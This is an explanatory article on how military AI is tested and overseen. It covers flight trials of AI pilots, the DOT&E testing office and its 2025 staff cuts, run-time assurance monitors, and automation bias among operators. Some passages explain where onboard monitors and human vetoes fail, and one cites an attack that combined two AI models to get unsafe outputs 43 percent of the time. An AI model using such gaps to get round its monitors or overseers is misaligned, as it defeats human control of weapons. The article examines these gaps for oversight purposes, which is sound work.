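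The test conditions were also easier than those in a war. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative opponents. A safety analysis for a different kind of neural-network flight test, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), illustrates how cautious such trials are. It limited flights to daylight and clear weather, and required the team to plan every scenario in advance and evaluate it in simulation. These precautions are reasonable with people on board, but they exclude many of the conditions in which a learned model is most likely to fail.

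The Air Force has since dealt with one of these gaps. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). If the 27 intercepts were the only attempts and were independent, they would support about 89 percent reliability against that kind of target. But intercepts on the same flight share the same weather and sensor, so the supported figure is lower. A single trainer is also much easier to intercept than several fighters using decoys and jamming.

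DARPA and the Air Force have moved the work to standard F-16s, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in war and how far people can trust it (DARPA, 2026). According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range by September 2026, and DARPA's next step was combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and long-range missiles.

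### The Gripen E and Centaur

Saab and the German company Helsing had already tested AI for combat beyond visual range in 2025. They put Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter and made three flights between 28 May and 3 June, with funding from Sweden's defence procurement agency. Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn a higher reward. All three flights took place over the Baltic with a safety pilot on standby, according to Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025). TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reported that by the third flight, Centaur was facing a Gripen D with a human pilot.

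The test team varied the missions and at times withheld essential data from Centaur, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. This is a better test than repeating one rehearsed encounter, because a program that has only memorised a few situations is more likely to fail when conditions change. But three flawless flights, counted as three trials, would show with 95 percent confidence only that Centaur is at least 37 percent reliable. The flights show that Centaur can work on a fighter already in production, but they provide little evidence of how often it would make a bad decision.

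Accounts differ on whether Centaur or the pilot flew the aircraft. According to Saab's press release, carried in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), the aircraft gave control to Centaur, which carried out the manoeuvres. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reported that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third flight, and that the first two took place "via a simulator". Since Saab counted three flights, the first two were probably real flights against simulated opponents. Saab is the more direct source on who flew the aircraft, but it was also promoting its product.

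Reports also differ in how they describe firing. Breaking Defense reported that Centaur cued the pilot to fire, while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reported that it "issued fire commands". Both descriptions are consistent with Centaur recommending a shot and the pilot deciding whether to take it. Neither description includes how much time the pilot had or whether the pilot ever turned down a recommendation.

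In September 2026, Helsing reported that its AI, Centaur, had won several simulated air battles against real pilots at a demonstration for a German minister in Munich (*KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten*, 2026). This time Centaur flew a simulated version of Helsing's own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa. The result suggests that Centaur is a strong opponent under the simulator's rules, but the demonstration was not an independent test. Nobody can yet compare the simulated jet with the real one, which is not due to make its first flight until 2027, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).

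## How are performance claims reported and checked?

Helsing, which makes Centaur, reported the system's simulated victories. Most public claims about military AI come from a developer or a defence ministry, and they usually describe a long series of tests in a sentence or two. To judge such a claim, readers need to know which tests came before it and who saw the results.

### From a company's test to a press release

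Suppose a company develops a tank recognition model for a US Army drone. The company tests it first, on images it chose, and sees every result, but the army sees only what the contract allows. According to *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025), a paper in favour of reforming military testing, the US Senate proposed a new route for testing software in 2025 under which the government would own the test data. The proposal suggests that the government did not always own this data already.

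Government engineers then run developmental tests to find faults and check that the drone meets its specification. Their results can be very different from the company's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reported on a flying program whose new manoeuvres in simulation had excited its developers. Test pilots switched the program off when it flew the same manoeuvres in a real aircraft.

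The operational test comes next. Ordinary soldiers use the drone in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. The army's own test unit normally runs the test. For the most important weapons, an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the test plan and writes its own evaluation.

| Stage | Who runs or writes it | Who can normally see the results |
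|---|---|---|
| Company test | The developer | The developer, and the army as far as the contract allows |
| Developmental test | Government engineers, often with the developer | The army's programme office, the testers and usually the developer |
| Operational test | The army's test unit, with ordinary soldiers | The test unit, the programme office and, for weapons it oversees, DOT&E |
| Full evaluation, often classified | DOT&E or the army's evaluators | Officials and lawmakers with the right clearance |
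| Public summary | The same evaluators, after removing secrets | Anyone, if officials publish it |
| Press release | Press officers or marketing staff | Anyone |

Performance reports lose detail at almost every step. The public summary may omit the most important weaknesses because an enemy could exploit them. In January 2022, Breaking Defense reported that DOT&E had withheld information on 22 programmes from the public version of its annual report.

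A company can issue a press release after its first test, without waiting for the other stages, and choose the most flattering number. The AUKUS announcements came without a published evaluation, and Project AMMO's 97 percent figure measures speed, not detection.

### What makes a claim checkable?

Nobody can check a claim that a model "finds tanks with 95 percent accuracy" without knowing which model was tested, on which pictures, and how accuracy was defined. A checkable claim would need nine details, shown here for an invented test.

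| Detail | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect tanks in daylight video and mark each with a box | The model may only have told pictures of tanks from pictures of empty fields |
| Model version | Version 12, compressed for the drone, with the file's fingerprint | The drone may carry version 13 |
| Test data | Video from two sites that do not appear in the training data | The model may have memorised the scenery |
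| Conditions | Heights of 50 to 150 metres, rain on a third of flights, nets on half the tanks | Every flight may have taken place on a clear day |
| Number of trials | 60 independent encounters with tanks, of which the model detected 57 | The "95 percent" may be 19 out of 20 |
| False alarms | 2 percent of other objects | The model may report almost everything as a tank |
| Uncertainty | True detection rate between 86 and 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence | Readers may treat 95 percent as exact |
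| Comparison | Version 11 detected 51 tanks in the same 60 encounters | The old version, or a soldier with binoculars, may do better |
| Tester | An army unit that answers to neither the developer nor the buyer | The developer may have chosen the test and dropped the bad days |

The version is the detail that goes out of date fastest, since every retraining changes it.

A government that keeps the test conditions secret can still publish the number of trials, the version tested and the name of the test unit, and let an auditor with clearance confirm the rest.

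### A good detection rate with mostly false alerts

False alarms are the detail whose absence misleads readers most. Suppose the drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, 20 of them tanks. The model detects 95 percent of the tanks, which is 19. It also has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, which sounds low, but there are 9,980 other objects:

9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms.

The operator therefore receives about 219 alerts, of which 19 are right:

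19 ÷ 219 ≈ 8.7 percent.

Fewer than one alert in eleven is a tank. At 30 seconds each, an operator would need almost two hours to check them all. An autonomous weapon that attacked on every alert would hit about ten wrong objects for each tank. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19 percent, less than a tenth of the original rate.

The company could truthfully describe this model in a press release as 95 percent effective at finding tanks, or as 98 percent accurate, since it classified about 9,800 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Precision rises when tanks are more common, so the company could also test the model on 100 tanks and 100 other objects. The model would find 95 tanks and raise only 2 false alarms, and the company could then claim that 98 percent of the model's alerts were right.

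A sample of 20 tanks is also very small. If the 95 percent figure is based only on 19 detections out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 percent.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, when the armed services ran their own tests and had a record of reporting good results for weapons that later failed. An early case was the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. According to Jones, it mistook a latrine's exhaust fans for enemy aircraft during operational testing and fired at them. The Pentagon cancelled the gun shortly after DOT&E judged it ineffective.

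The law requires the president to choose the director of operational test and evaluation "without regard to political affiliation", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a service can't keep a bad result from lawmakers. Operational tests also have some force because major programmes must go through them before full-rate production.

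DOT&E oversees only the Pentagon programmes on its oversight list, which are very expensive, interest Congress or the Pentagon's leaders, or provide a critical capability. A retrained recognition model for a cheap drone could easily fall outside the list. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, counted 173 systems on the list at the end of September 2025. Over that fiscal year, the office approved 87 test plans and published 28 system evaluations.

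It judged the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. It had enough evidence to assess the effectiveness of only 11 systems, and found 4 effective, 4 partly effective and 3 ineffective. The share found effective was 36 percent, down from 53 percent over the previous nine years. This fall may mean little, because if the underlying rate were still 53 percent, 4 or fewer of 11 systems would be found effective by chance about one time in five.

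These totals cover everything from missiles to trucks and don't show how well AI performs. DOT&E mostly described what testers still need for AI and autonomy. It wants them to keep checking simulations against live tests, and to survey operators about workload, fatigue and frustration as the use of AI grows. It also plans to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the report's chapter on ranges and staff, says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis. It also calls for simulated ranges where testers can run an autonomous vehicle's real hardware and software.

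Neither the report's introduction nor that chapter includes a method for evaluating a model that engineers keep retraining. The office has known about the problem for years. Slides from 2023 on the website of NDIA, a defence industry association, show that DOT&E's research priorities include test requirements for systems built to change over time. The slides also include a warning that the services may field AI before testers know how to test it adequately.

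In the report, DOT&E listed differences between the tested and fielded systems among its reasons for judging tests inadequate. It recommended completing tests with the hardware and software that the services intend to field, which is hard to do with a model that is retrained every week.

### The 2025 staff cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end contractor support within a week. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

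The cut was more than 60 percent, whichever of three starting counts is used. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. A defence official counted 82 civilians actually working there. A table of posts by department from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, adds up to 89.

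The number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. The GAO table shows that the departments for air, naval and land warfare, which presumably handle most drones and uncrewed vehicles, fell from 48 posts to 14 and then recovered only to 19. Space and cyber together fell from 24 to 8 and then recovered to 18.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) concluded that the changes had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These staff have an interest in more hiring, but they also know the work best. Defense News noted that GAO had identified a risk and had not confirmed any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops this way.

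DOT&E's oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some of the drop came from removing programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than from staff cuts. The limited coverage of fast-track purchases is a bigger concern for AI. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a route for fielding new equipment quickly. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

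The cuts also stopped a contract, which disrupted DOT&E's access to the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, manages that data. Such a gap would matter most for a model that keeps changing, since evaluators rely on its earlier results. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, and asked whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes.

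### The dispute over faster testing

Hegseth explained the wider policy in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon accepts that some of what it buys may not work well, so that troops don't have to fight with old equipment while they wait. The argument is strong for recognition models, because if the enemy changes its camouflage every month, a model that spends a year in testing will be out of date when it arrives, however good its score.

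Jones criticises the old arrangement in more detail. Programme managers described DOT&E as a "black box" that gave slow feedback and asked for new tests late in development. The company, the government's engineers and the operational testers also tended to work one after another, each with their own data. Jones favours testing throughout a system's life. This suits a model that changes after fielding much better than one large test before production does. The Senate's proposal would have replaced DOT&E's power to approve test plans in advance with continuous review of incoming data.

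Amy Henninger became DOT&E's director on 23 March 2026, according to its *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Before her appointment, she told senators that troops "do not need perfection" but do need confidence in where their equipment works and where it doesn't. Even an 80 percent detection rate would give them that confidence if its limits were stated.

Critics don't generally object to testing earlier and more often. GAO recommended both in December 2025, asking the Pentagon to involve testers from the start and test repeatedly during development. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) in August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the Pentagon and the services had not yet addressed any of the 13. They also complained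 that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the staff cuts.

The two sides disagree about whether a much smaller office can do this work. Continuous testing produces more data and more versions to evaluate, so it seems to need more evaluators, or at least much better software. The claim that DOT&E was a major cause of delay is also doubtful. As Jones acknowledges, GAO found in 2015 that significant disputes had affected fewer than 10 percent of the programmes it reviewed and usually had modest effects on cost and schedule. The case for changing how the Pentagon tests is therefore much stronger than the case for cutting most of the testers.

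### Public test reports disappear from the website

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers now need a card issued to Pentagon staff and contractors to read the reports. Earlier that month, DOT&E's *Publications* page still offered the public a list of the programmes under oversight, though only cardholders could open the weekly updates.

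A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The danger is real, since AI can connect details scattered across thousands of pages far faster than an analyst could. But it is a poor reason to hide old reports that anyone could already have copied. On 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's site for people who knew the addresses, and POGO has put copies online.

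Withholding future reports would have more effect. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version that can be distributed without restriction, and POGO points to a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Officials can already remove dangerous details from the public version. If they restrict the whole report, outsiders also lose the figures on how many tests were adequate, and those figures would be of little use to an enemy.

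### Who checks military AI in Britain?

Britain appears to have no public equivalent of DOT&E's annual report. The National Audit Office examines whether defence programmes give value for money, but it doesn't approve weapon trials or publish evaluations of each weapon's performance. The Ministry of Defence and its laboratory, Dstl, both announced and took part in the AUKUS trials. They may have tested the models well, but outsiders have to rely on their account.

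The ministry sensibly defines test and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence, used to understand and improve systems and to assure that they are safe and fit for purpose (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). However, such evidence can exist without anyone outside the ministry seeing it.

Two analyses from October 2026 criticise this arrangement. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the armed forces use AI. They note that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and warn that this rapid investment could undermine security if safeguards don't keep up. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence,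 Overton (2026) criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Both analyses make policy arguments and don't establish that any particular British model performs badly.

Britain also depends heavily on American technology, and the two governments announced a new partnership on AI and autonomy in September. British officials can presumably ask the Pentagon for test results, but MPs and journalists can't, so the removal of DOT&E's reports leaves them with less information about systems that British forces may buy or work beside.

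### How much confidence can current tests justify?

Even a complete, public and independent test report would not fully show how a system will perform in battle. Richard and colleagues examined this problem for agentic AI used in command and control, the work of directing forces. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and Richard and colleagues asked what such measures could achieve.

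The case for trusting a system consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For the tank-detection model, the claim might be that it will detect at least 85 percent of tanks at the front in January. The evidence is 57 detections in 60 encounters on a training range in June. The argument would have to explain why the June result should hold in January. A team can complete all the required tests and paperwork without having a good explanation.

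For agentic systems, Richard and colleagues found that this connecting argument is the weakest part. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. For instance, testers assume that they can specify a system's inputs in advance, that repeated trials sample a stable process, and that results stay valid until somebody declares a change. An agent that chooses its own sources violates the first assumption. An agent with a memory can violate the last, because it may carry its own guesses from one shift to the next. Its behavior may then change while its version number stays the same, so no rule triggers a new test.

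They also argue that testing components separately isn't enough. In one experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, compared with less than 3 percent when attacking either model alone.

They conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. If the methods mature, testers might be able to support narrower claims, for example that a system stays within one defined role, that software checks its most dangerous actions against fixed rules, or that its results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. Some of the evidence can come only from actual use, so the decision to field the system has to remain open to revision.

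The paper reviews existing literature and presents five invented scenarios but does not test a real system, so its conclusion is only as reliable as its interpretation of other people's work. It also leaves out ordinary machine learning, which most target recognition models use. Those models are easier to test in one respect, because their weights stay fixed between releases and each retraining can be recorded. Online learning lacks this advantage because it has no release step.

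Richard and colleagues suggest attaching expiry conditions to test evidence and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This would suit recognition models just as well. The tank model's June result, for example, could expire when engineers retrain the model, the drone gets a new camera, or the first snow falls.

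## What can stop a changed model once the vehicle is under way?

If the first snow falls or an updated model arrives while a drone is in the air, nobody can repeat the tests before the drone's next detection. The remaining safeguards are automatic limits on board and a person connected by radio. Automatic limits can keep a vehicle inside its permitted area even when its steering model is new and unreliable, but they can't confirm that an object labelled "tank" is a tank. A person can sometimes confirm this with enough time, a working link and some idea of the mistakes the new model makes.

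### How run-time assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue as an example of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler monitor overrides the main controller when the vehicle is about to leave set limits. The monitor works the same way whether the main controller is a human pilot or a learned model, so it suits a model that keeps changing.

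Take an uncrewed ground vehicle that is driving towards the edge of its permitted area at 10 metres a second. Several times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It reads the vehicle's position, speed and direction, and the latest command from the steering model.
2. It predicts where the vehicle will be, and how fast it will be moving, if it follows that command for the next half second.
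3. It calculates where the vehicle would stop if a simple backup controller then braked as hard as possible.
4. If the vehicle would stop inside the area, with some margin for error, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over and brakes.
5. The backup keeps control until the vehicle meets a release condition, such as the operator's permission. Some designs return control to the steering model as soon as the vehicle is safe again.

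If the brakes slow the vehicle by 2 metres a second every second, the stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres.

The vehicle covers another 5 metres in the half second before braking. With 10 metres allowed for errors in the measured position, the backup has to take over about 40 metres from the edge. If the monitor waited until the vehicle reached the edge, the vehicle would stop 25 metres outside. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

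Engineers can work out the safe combinations of position and speed in advance and store them, or the onboard computer can simulate the stop each time. Stored limits are quick to check but very hard to calculate for complicated vehicles. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but a poor forecast makes it unreliable. Newer methods change the steering command just enough to keep the vehicle safe, instead of handing control to a backup.

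A fixed-wing drone can't stop, so its backup is usually to fly in a circle. At 30 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 160 metres, so the drone needs a correspondingly larger margin. Circling keeps the drone within the monitor's limits, but it may also keep it within range of enemy guns. The monitor protects the vehicle only from dangers that engineers have written into those limits.

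Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller, which is a great advantage for a force that retrains often. This holds only if an update to the controller can't alter the monitor, so the monitor should have its own protected memory and signing key. The vehicle must also handle as the monitor's calculations assume. A drone with ice on its wings or an unusually heavy payload turns more widely, so the monitor's guarantee may no longer apply.

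Even with a monitor, the vehicle still needs a reasonably good steering model. If a bad update keeps steering it towards the boundary, it may spend the whole mission braking. The US Department of Defense's guidebook warns that the monitor, the learned model and the backup form a more complicated system with new ways to fail. Testers have to confirm that the monitor recognises trouble in time, that the handover works in both directions and that the backup can do its job. They also have to look for bad interactions, such as a vehicle that switches back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary.

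### Limits on area, time and target

Before launch, a commander can limit the area and period in which a weapon operates and the kinds of target it may attack. A simple monitor can enforce the area and time limits using only the weapon's position and a clock, whatever model is on board.

Electronic warfare can undermine even these limits. If the enemy feeds the vehicle false satellite signals, the monitor enforces the boundary in the wrong place. The vehicle can instead estimate its position from its own measured movements, but the error grows with time. If the estimate drifts by 1 metre a second, the safety margin has to grow by 600 metres over ten minutes without a reliable position fix. That might leave no usable space in a small permitted area, in which case the vehicle should go home or stop.

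Area limits reduce the number of objects the recognition model can misidentify, though they don't make it more accurate. If civilian vehicles are evenly spread, shrinking the area from 10 square kilometres to 1 excludes nine-tenths of them. Time limits matter because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 25 kilometres in half an hour, so a road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees when the weapon arrives.

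A limit on target type is much weaker than a limit on area or time, though they look similar in a mission plan, because it relies on the model's own labels. Suppose the retrained model labels an ambulance "armoured carrier". The monitor can confirm that the ambulance is inside the area, that time remains, and that "armoured carrier" is on the list of permitted targets, so the weapon may attack the ambulance. The list is still the one the commander approved, but the update has changed which objects it covers.

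The monitor can't correct this because it has no independent definition of an armoured carrier. A few coordinates define the permitted area, but the vehicle's only working definition of a carrier is in the weights that the monitor would need to check.

Engineers can build a monitor that detects signs of an unreliable label. The guidebook suggests checking whether the image or the output falls outside the range covered in training, and whether a tiny change to the image would alter the result. If so, the system can switch to a simpler model or ask a person. These checks help with unfamiliar objects, but the ambulance may closely resemble the training images and get a label that is stable and confident but wrong. Retraining also changes what counts as familiar, so engineers have to update and retest this kind of monitor along with the model, which they don't have to do with the boundary monitor.

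Independent measurements help in some cases. A laser rangefinder can show that a "tank" is only 3 metres long, though it won't distinguish an ambulance from a carrier of the same size. A second recognition model can also act as a check. If each model mistakes 10 percent of ambulances for carriers and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 1 percent. But if engineers trained both on the same pictures, the models may make nearly all the same mistakes, and both could be wrong about close to 10 percent.

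### Returning to an earlier model

Even if the old model is still on board, it is hard to know when to switch back to it. Warning signs include the boundary monitor intervening more often, a jump in the number of alerts per kilometre, and the operator rejecting more alerts. The vehicle can also run both models on the same images and count how often their outputs differ. None of this proves that the new model is worse, because alerts may have increased because there are more tanks in the area. It would therefore be sensible for a weapon to suspend attacks and refer the decision to the operator, instead of changing models again on its own.

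Jamming may cut off contact between the vehicle and its commander. The commander could decide before launch that a vehicle that loses contact will revert to the model it took off with. This restores the version the commander knew about when ordering the launch, but the vehicle may no longer recognise the new enemy equipment that prompted the update. If the update corrected a dangerous fault, reverting would also bring back the fault, so engineers need a way to mark the faulty version as unfit for further use.

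US policy requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Switching everything off would crash a flying drone. A better design has separate controls for the weapon, the recognition model and the steering, so an operator who distrusts the model's labels can disable attacks and still bring the drone home.

### Approval, veto and limits before launch

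An operator can approve each attack, or hold a veto over attacks that will otherwise go ahead. A commander can also set limits before launch and let the weapon act within them. The three arrangements differ most when the operator does not respond, because the weapon then cannot attack under the first but can under the other two.

| Form of control | If the operator doesn't answer | If jamming cuts the link | If the model changes during the mission |
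|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | No attack takes place | No attack takes place, and the mission may fail | The operator can reject a wrong label, if they notice it |
| Holding a veto | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead, unless the weapon requires a live link | The operator has only the countdown in which to notice a new kind of mistake |
| Setting limits before launch | The weapon acts within its limits | The weapon acts within its limits | Area and time limits still apply, but the target labels may cover different objects |

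Designers can make a veto safer by starting the countdown only when the operator's station confirms that the alert has arrived and cancelling the attack if the link fails. Jamming then prevents attacks instead of removing the veto. But this also lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming it, which gives armies a strong reason to want weapons that need no link.

In one compromise, which Ukraine uses, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. If jamming cuts the link in the final seconds, the drone can still attack the chosen target, but the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or the drone's tracking software jumps to another vehicle.

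The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to finish an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's intent, or else obtain further orders or end the engagement. A jammed weapon can't obtain orders, so it has to stop when its time runs out. If the commander allows six hours, a faulty update may direct the weapon's attacks for most of that time.

### Seven and a half seconds per decision

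A working link doesn't guarantee that the operator has time to think. Consider an operator who supervises four vehicles, each of which raises an alert every 30 seconds. That makes eight alerts a minute, leaving

60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 seconds per decision.

In that time the operator has to open the picture from the right vehicle, find the object, decide what it is, check the map for friendly troops and press a button. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, the operator can complete three a minute, which leaves five objects unchecked. If each attack needs approval, those five wait, and the backlog grows by 300 an hour. If the weapons attack unless the operator vetoes within a short countdown, they may attack all five without anyone having looked.

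The average also makes the job look easier than it is, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose the operator needs 7 seconds for each and so appears to be just keeping up. If the alerts arrive at random, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait before the operator starts on one:

wait = check time × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*)),

where *u* is the share of time that the operator is busy. Here *u* is 7 ÷ 7.5, or about 0.93, and the wait is 49 seconds. A lorry moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 490 metres in that time. If the operator needs only 5 seconds per check, the average wait falls to 5 seconds.

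The most reliable remedy is to give each operator fewer vehicles. If each check takes 20 seconds, even one vehicle keeps an operator busy two-thirds of the time. Engineers can also raise the detection threshold, which leads to more missed detections, or group repeated alerts about the same object.

An update can unintentionally invalidate the calculation. If the new model doubles the alerts from eight to 16 a minute, the operator has 3.75 seconds for each, even though the number of vehicles and the official procedure have not changed. Such short review times support the warning witnesses gave Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

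### The Patriot cases and automation bias

Armies learned long before today's AI models that an operator with the authority to stop a weapon may fail to use it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) lists among the causes failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from incoming missiles, human failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

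These cases show that it is dangerous to treat an operator's presence as proof of control. But two accidents are too few to establish how often people follow bad advice from AI, and the Patriot was not a learning system. Experiments are better suited to measuring automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which these features were partly or fully hidden. They had 10 or 7 seconds per round, close to the time available to the operator of four vehicles. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation that they were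 told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was sometimes wrong, and they could keep their answer or change it.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers, at an estimated 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. The differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. But the pattern is a good reason to doubt that a short introductory course on AI will protect operators from over-reliance.

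People generally followed the AI adviser more often when the survey described it as extensively tested than when it was "still undergoing testing". However, those who had failed every practice round, and so were least able to spot an error, followed it about equally often under both descriptions.

Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow an AI's wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

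The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was still under test, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. This is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference, because the cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

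Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the number of rounds in the analysis is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" seem to be cases where people kept an answer that was already right. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, in which people overlook something, such as a tank, because the machine raised no alert.

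Real operators also get less feedback than people in experiments. Someone who rejects an alert may never find out whether the object was a tank. *The Belief Update Gate*, an August 2026 paper on how people's trust in AI changes with experience, summarises earlier research as finding that people who get little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on AI too much or too little.

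### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

With enough experience, operators learn where a model is reliable. They might accept its labels in open fields but check every "tank" label at the edge of a wood, where the model is often wrong. An update can make that knowledge harmful by changing where the model makes mistakes.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used a game to show that making an AI more accurate can make the people working with it perform worse. Online workers judged whether objects were defective with the help of an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also get the correct answer without the AI, but they earned nothing for it. To do well, they had to learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway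 through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 percent for some groups. Teams' scores improved when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When the AI began to fail on objects it had previously got right, teams did worse than those whose AI had not improved.

The payments show how this can happen. Suppose a worker has learned exactly which 20 objects in 100 the old AI gets wrong, and accepts its answer on the other 80. The worker earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The new AI gets only 15 wrong, but all 15 are among the 80 that the worker still trusts. Until the worker notices, the earnings are

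65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

The AI has become more accurate, and the team has lost almost everything it was earning.

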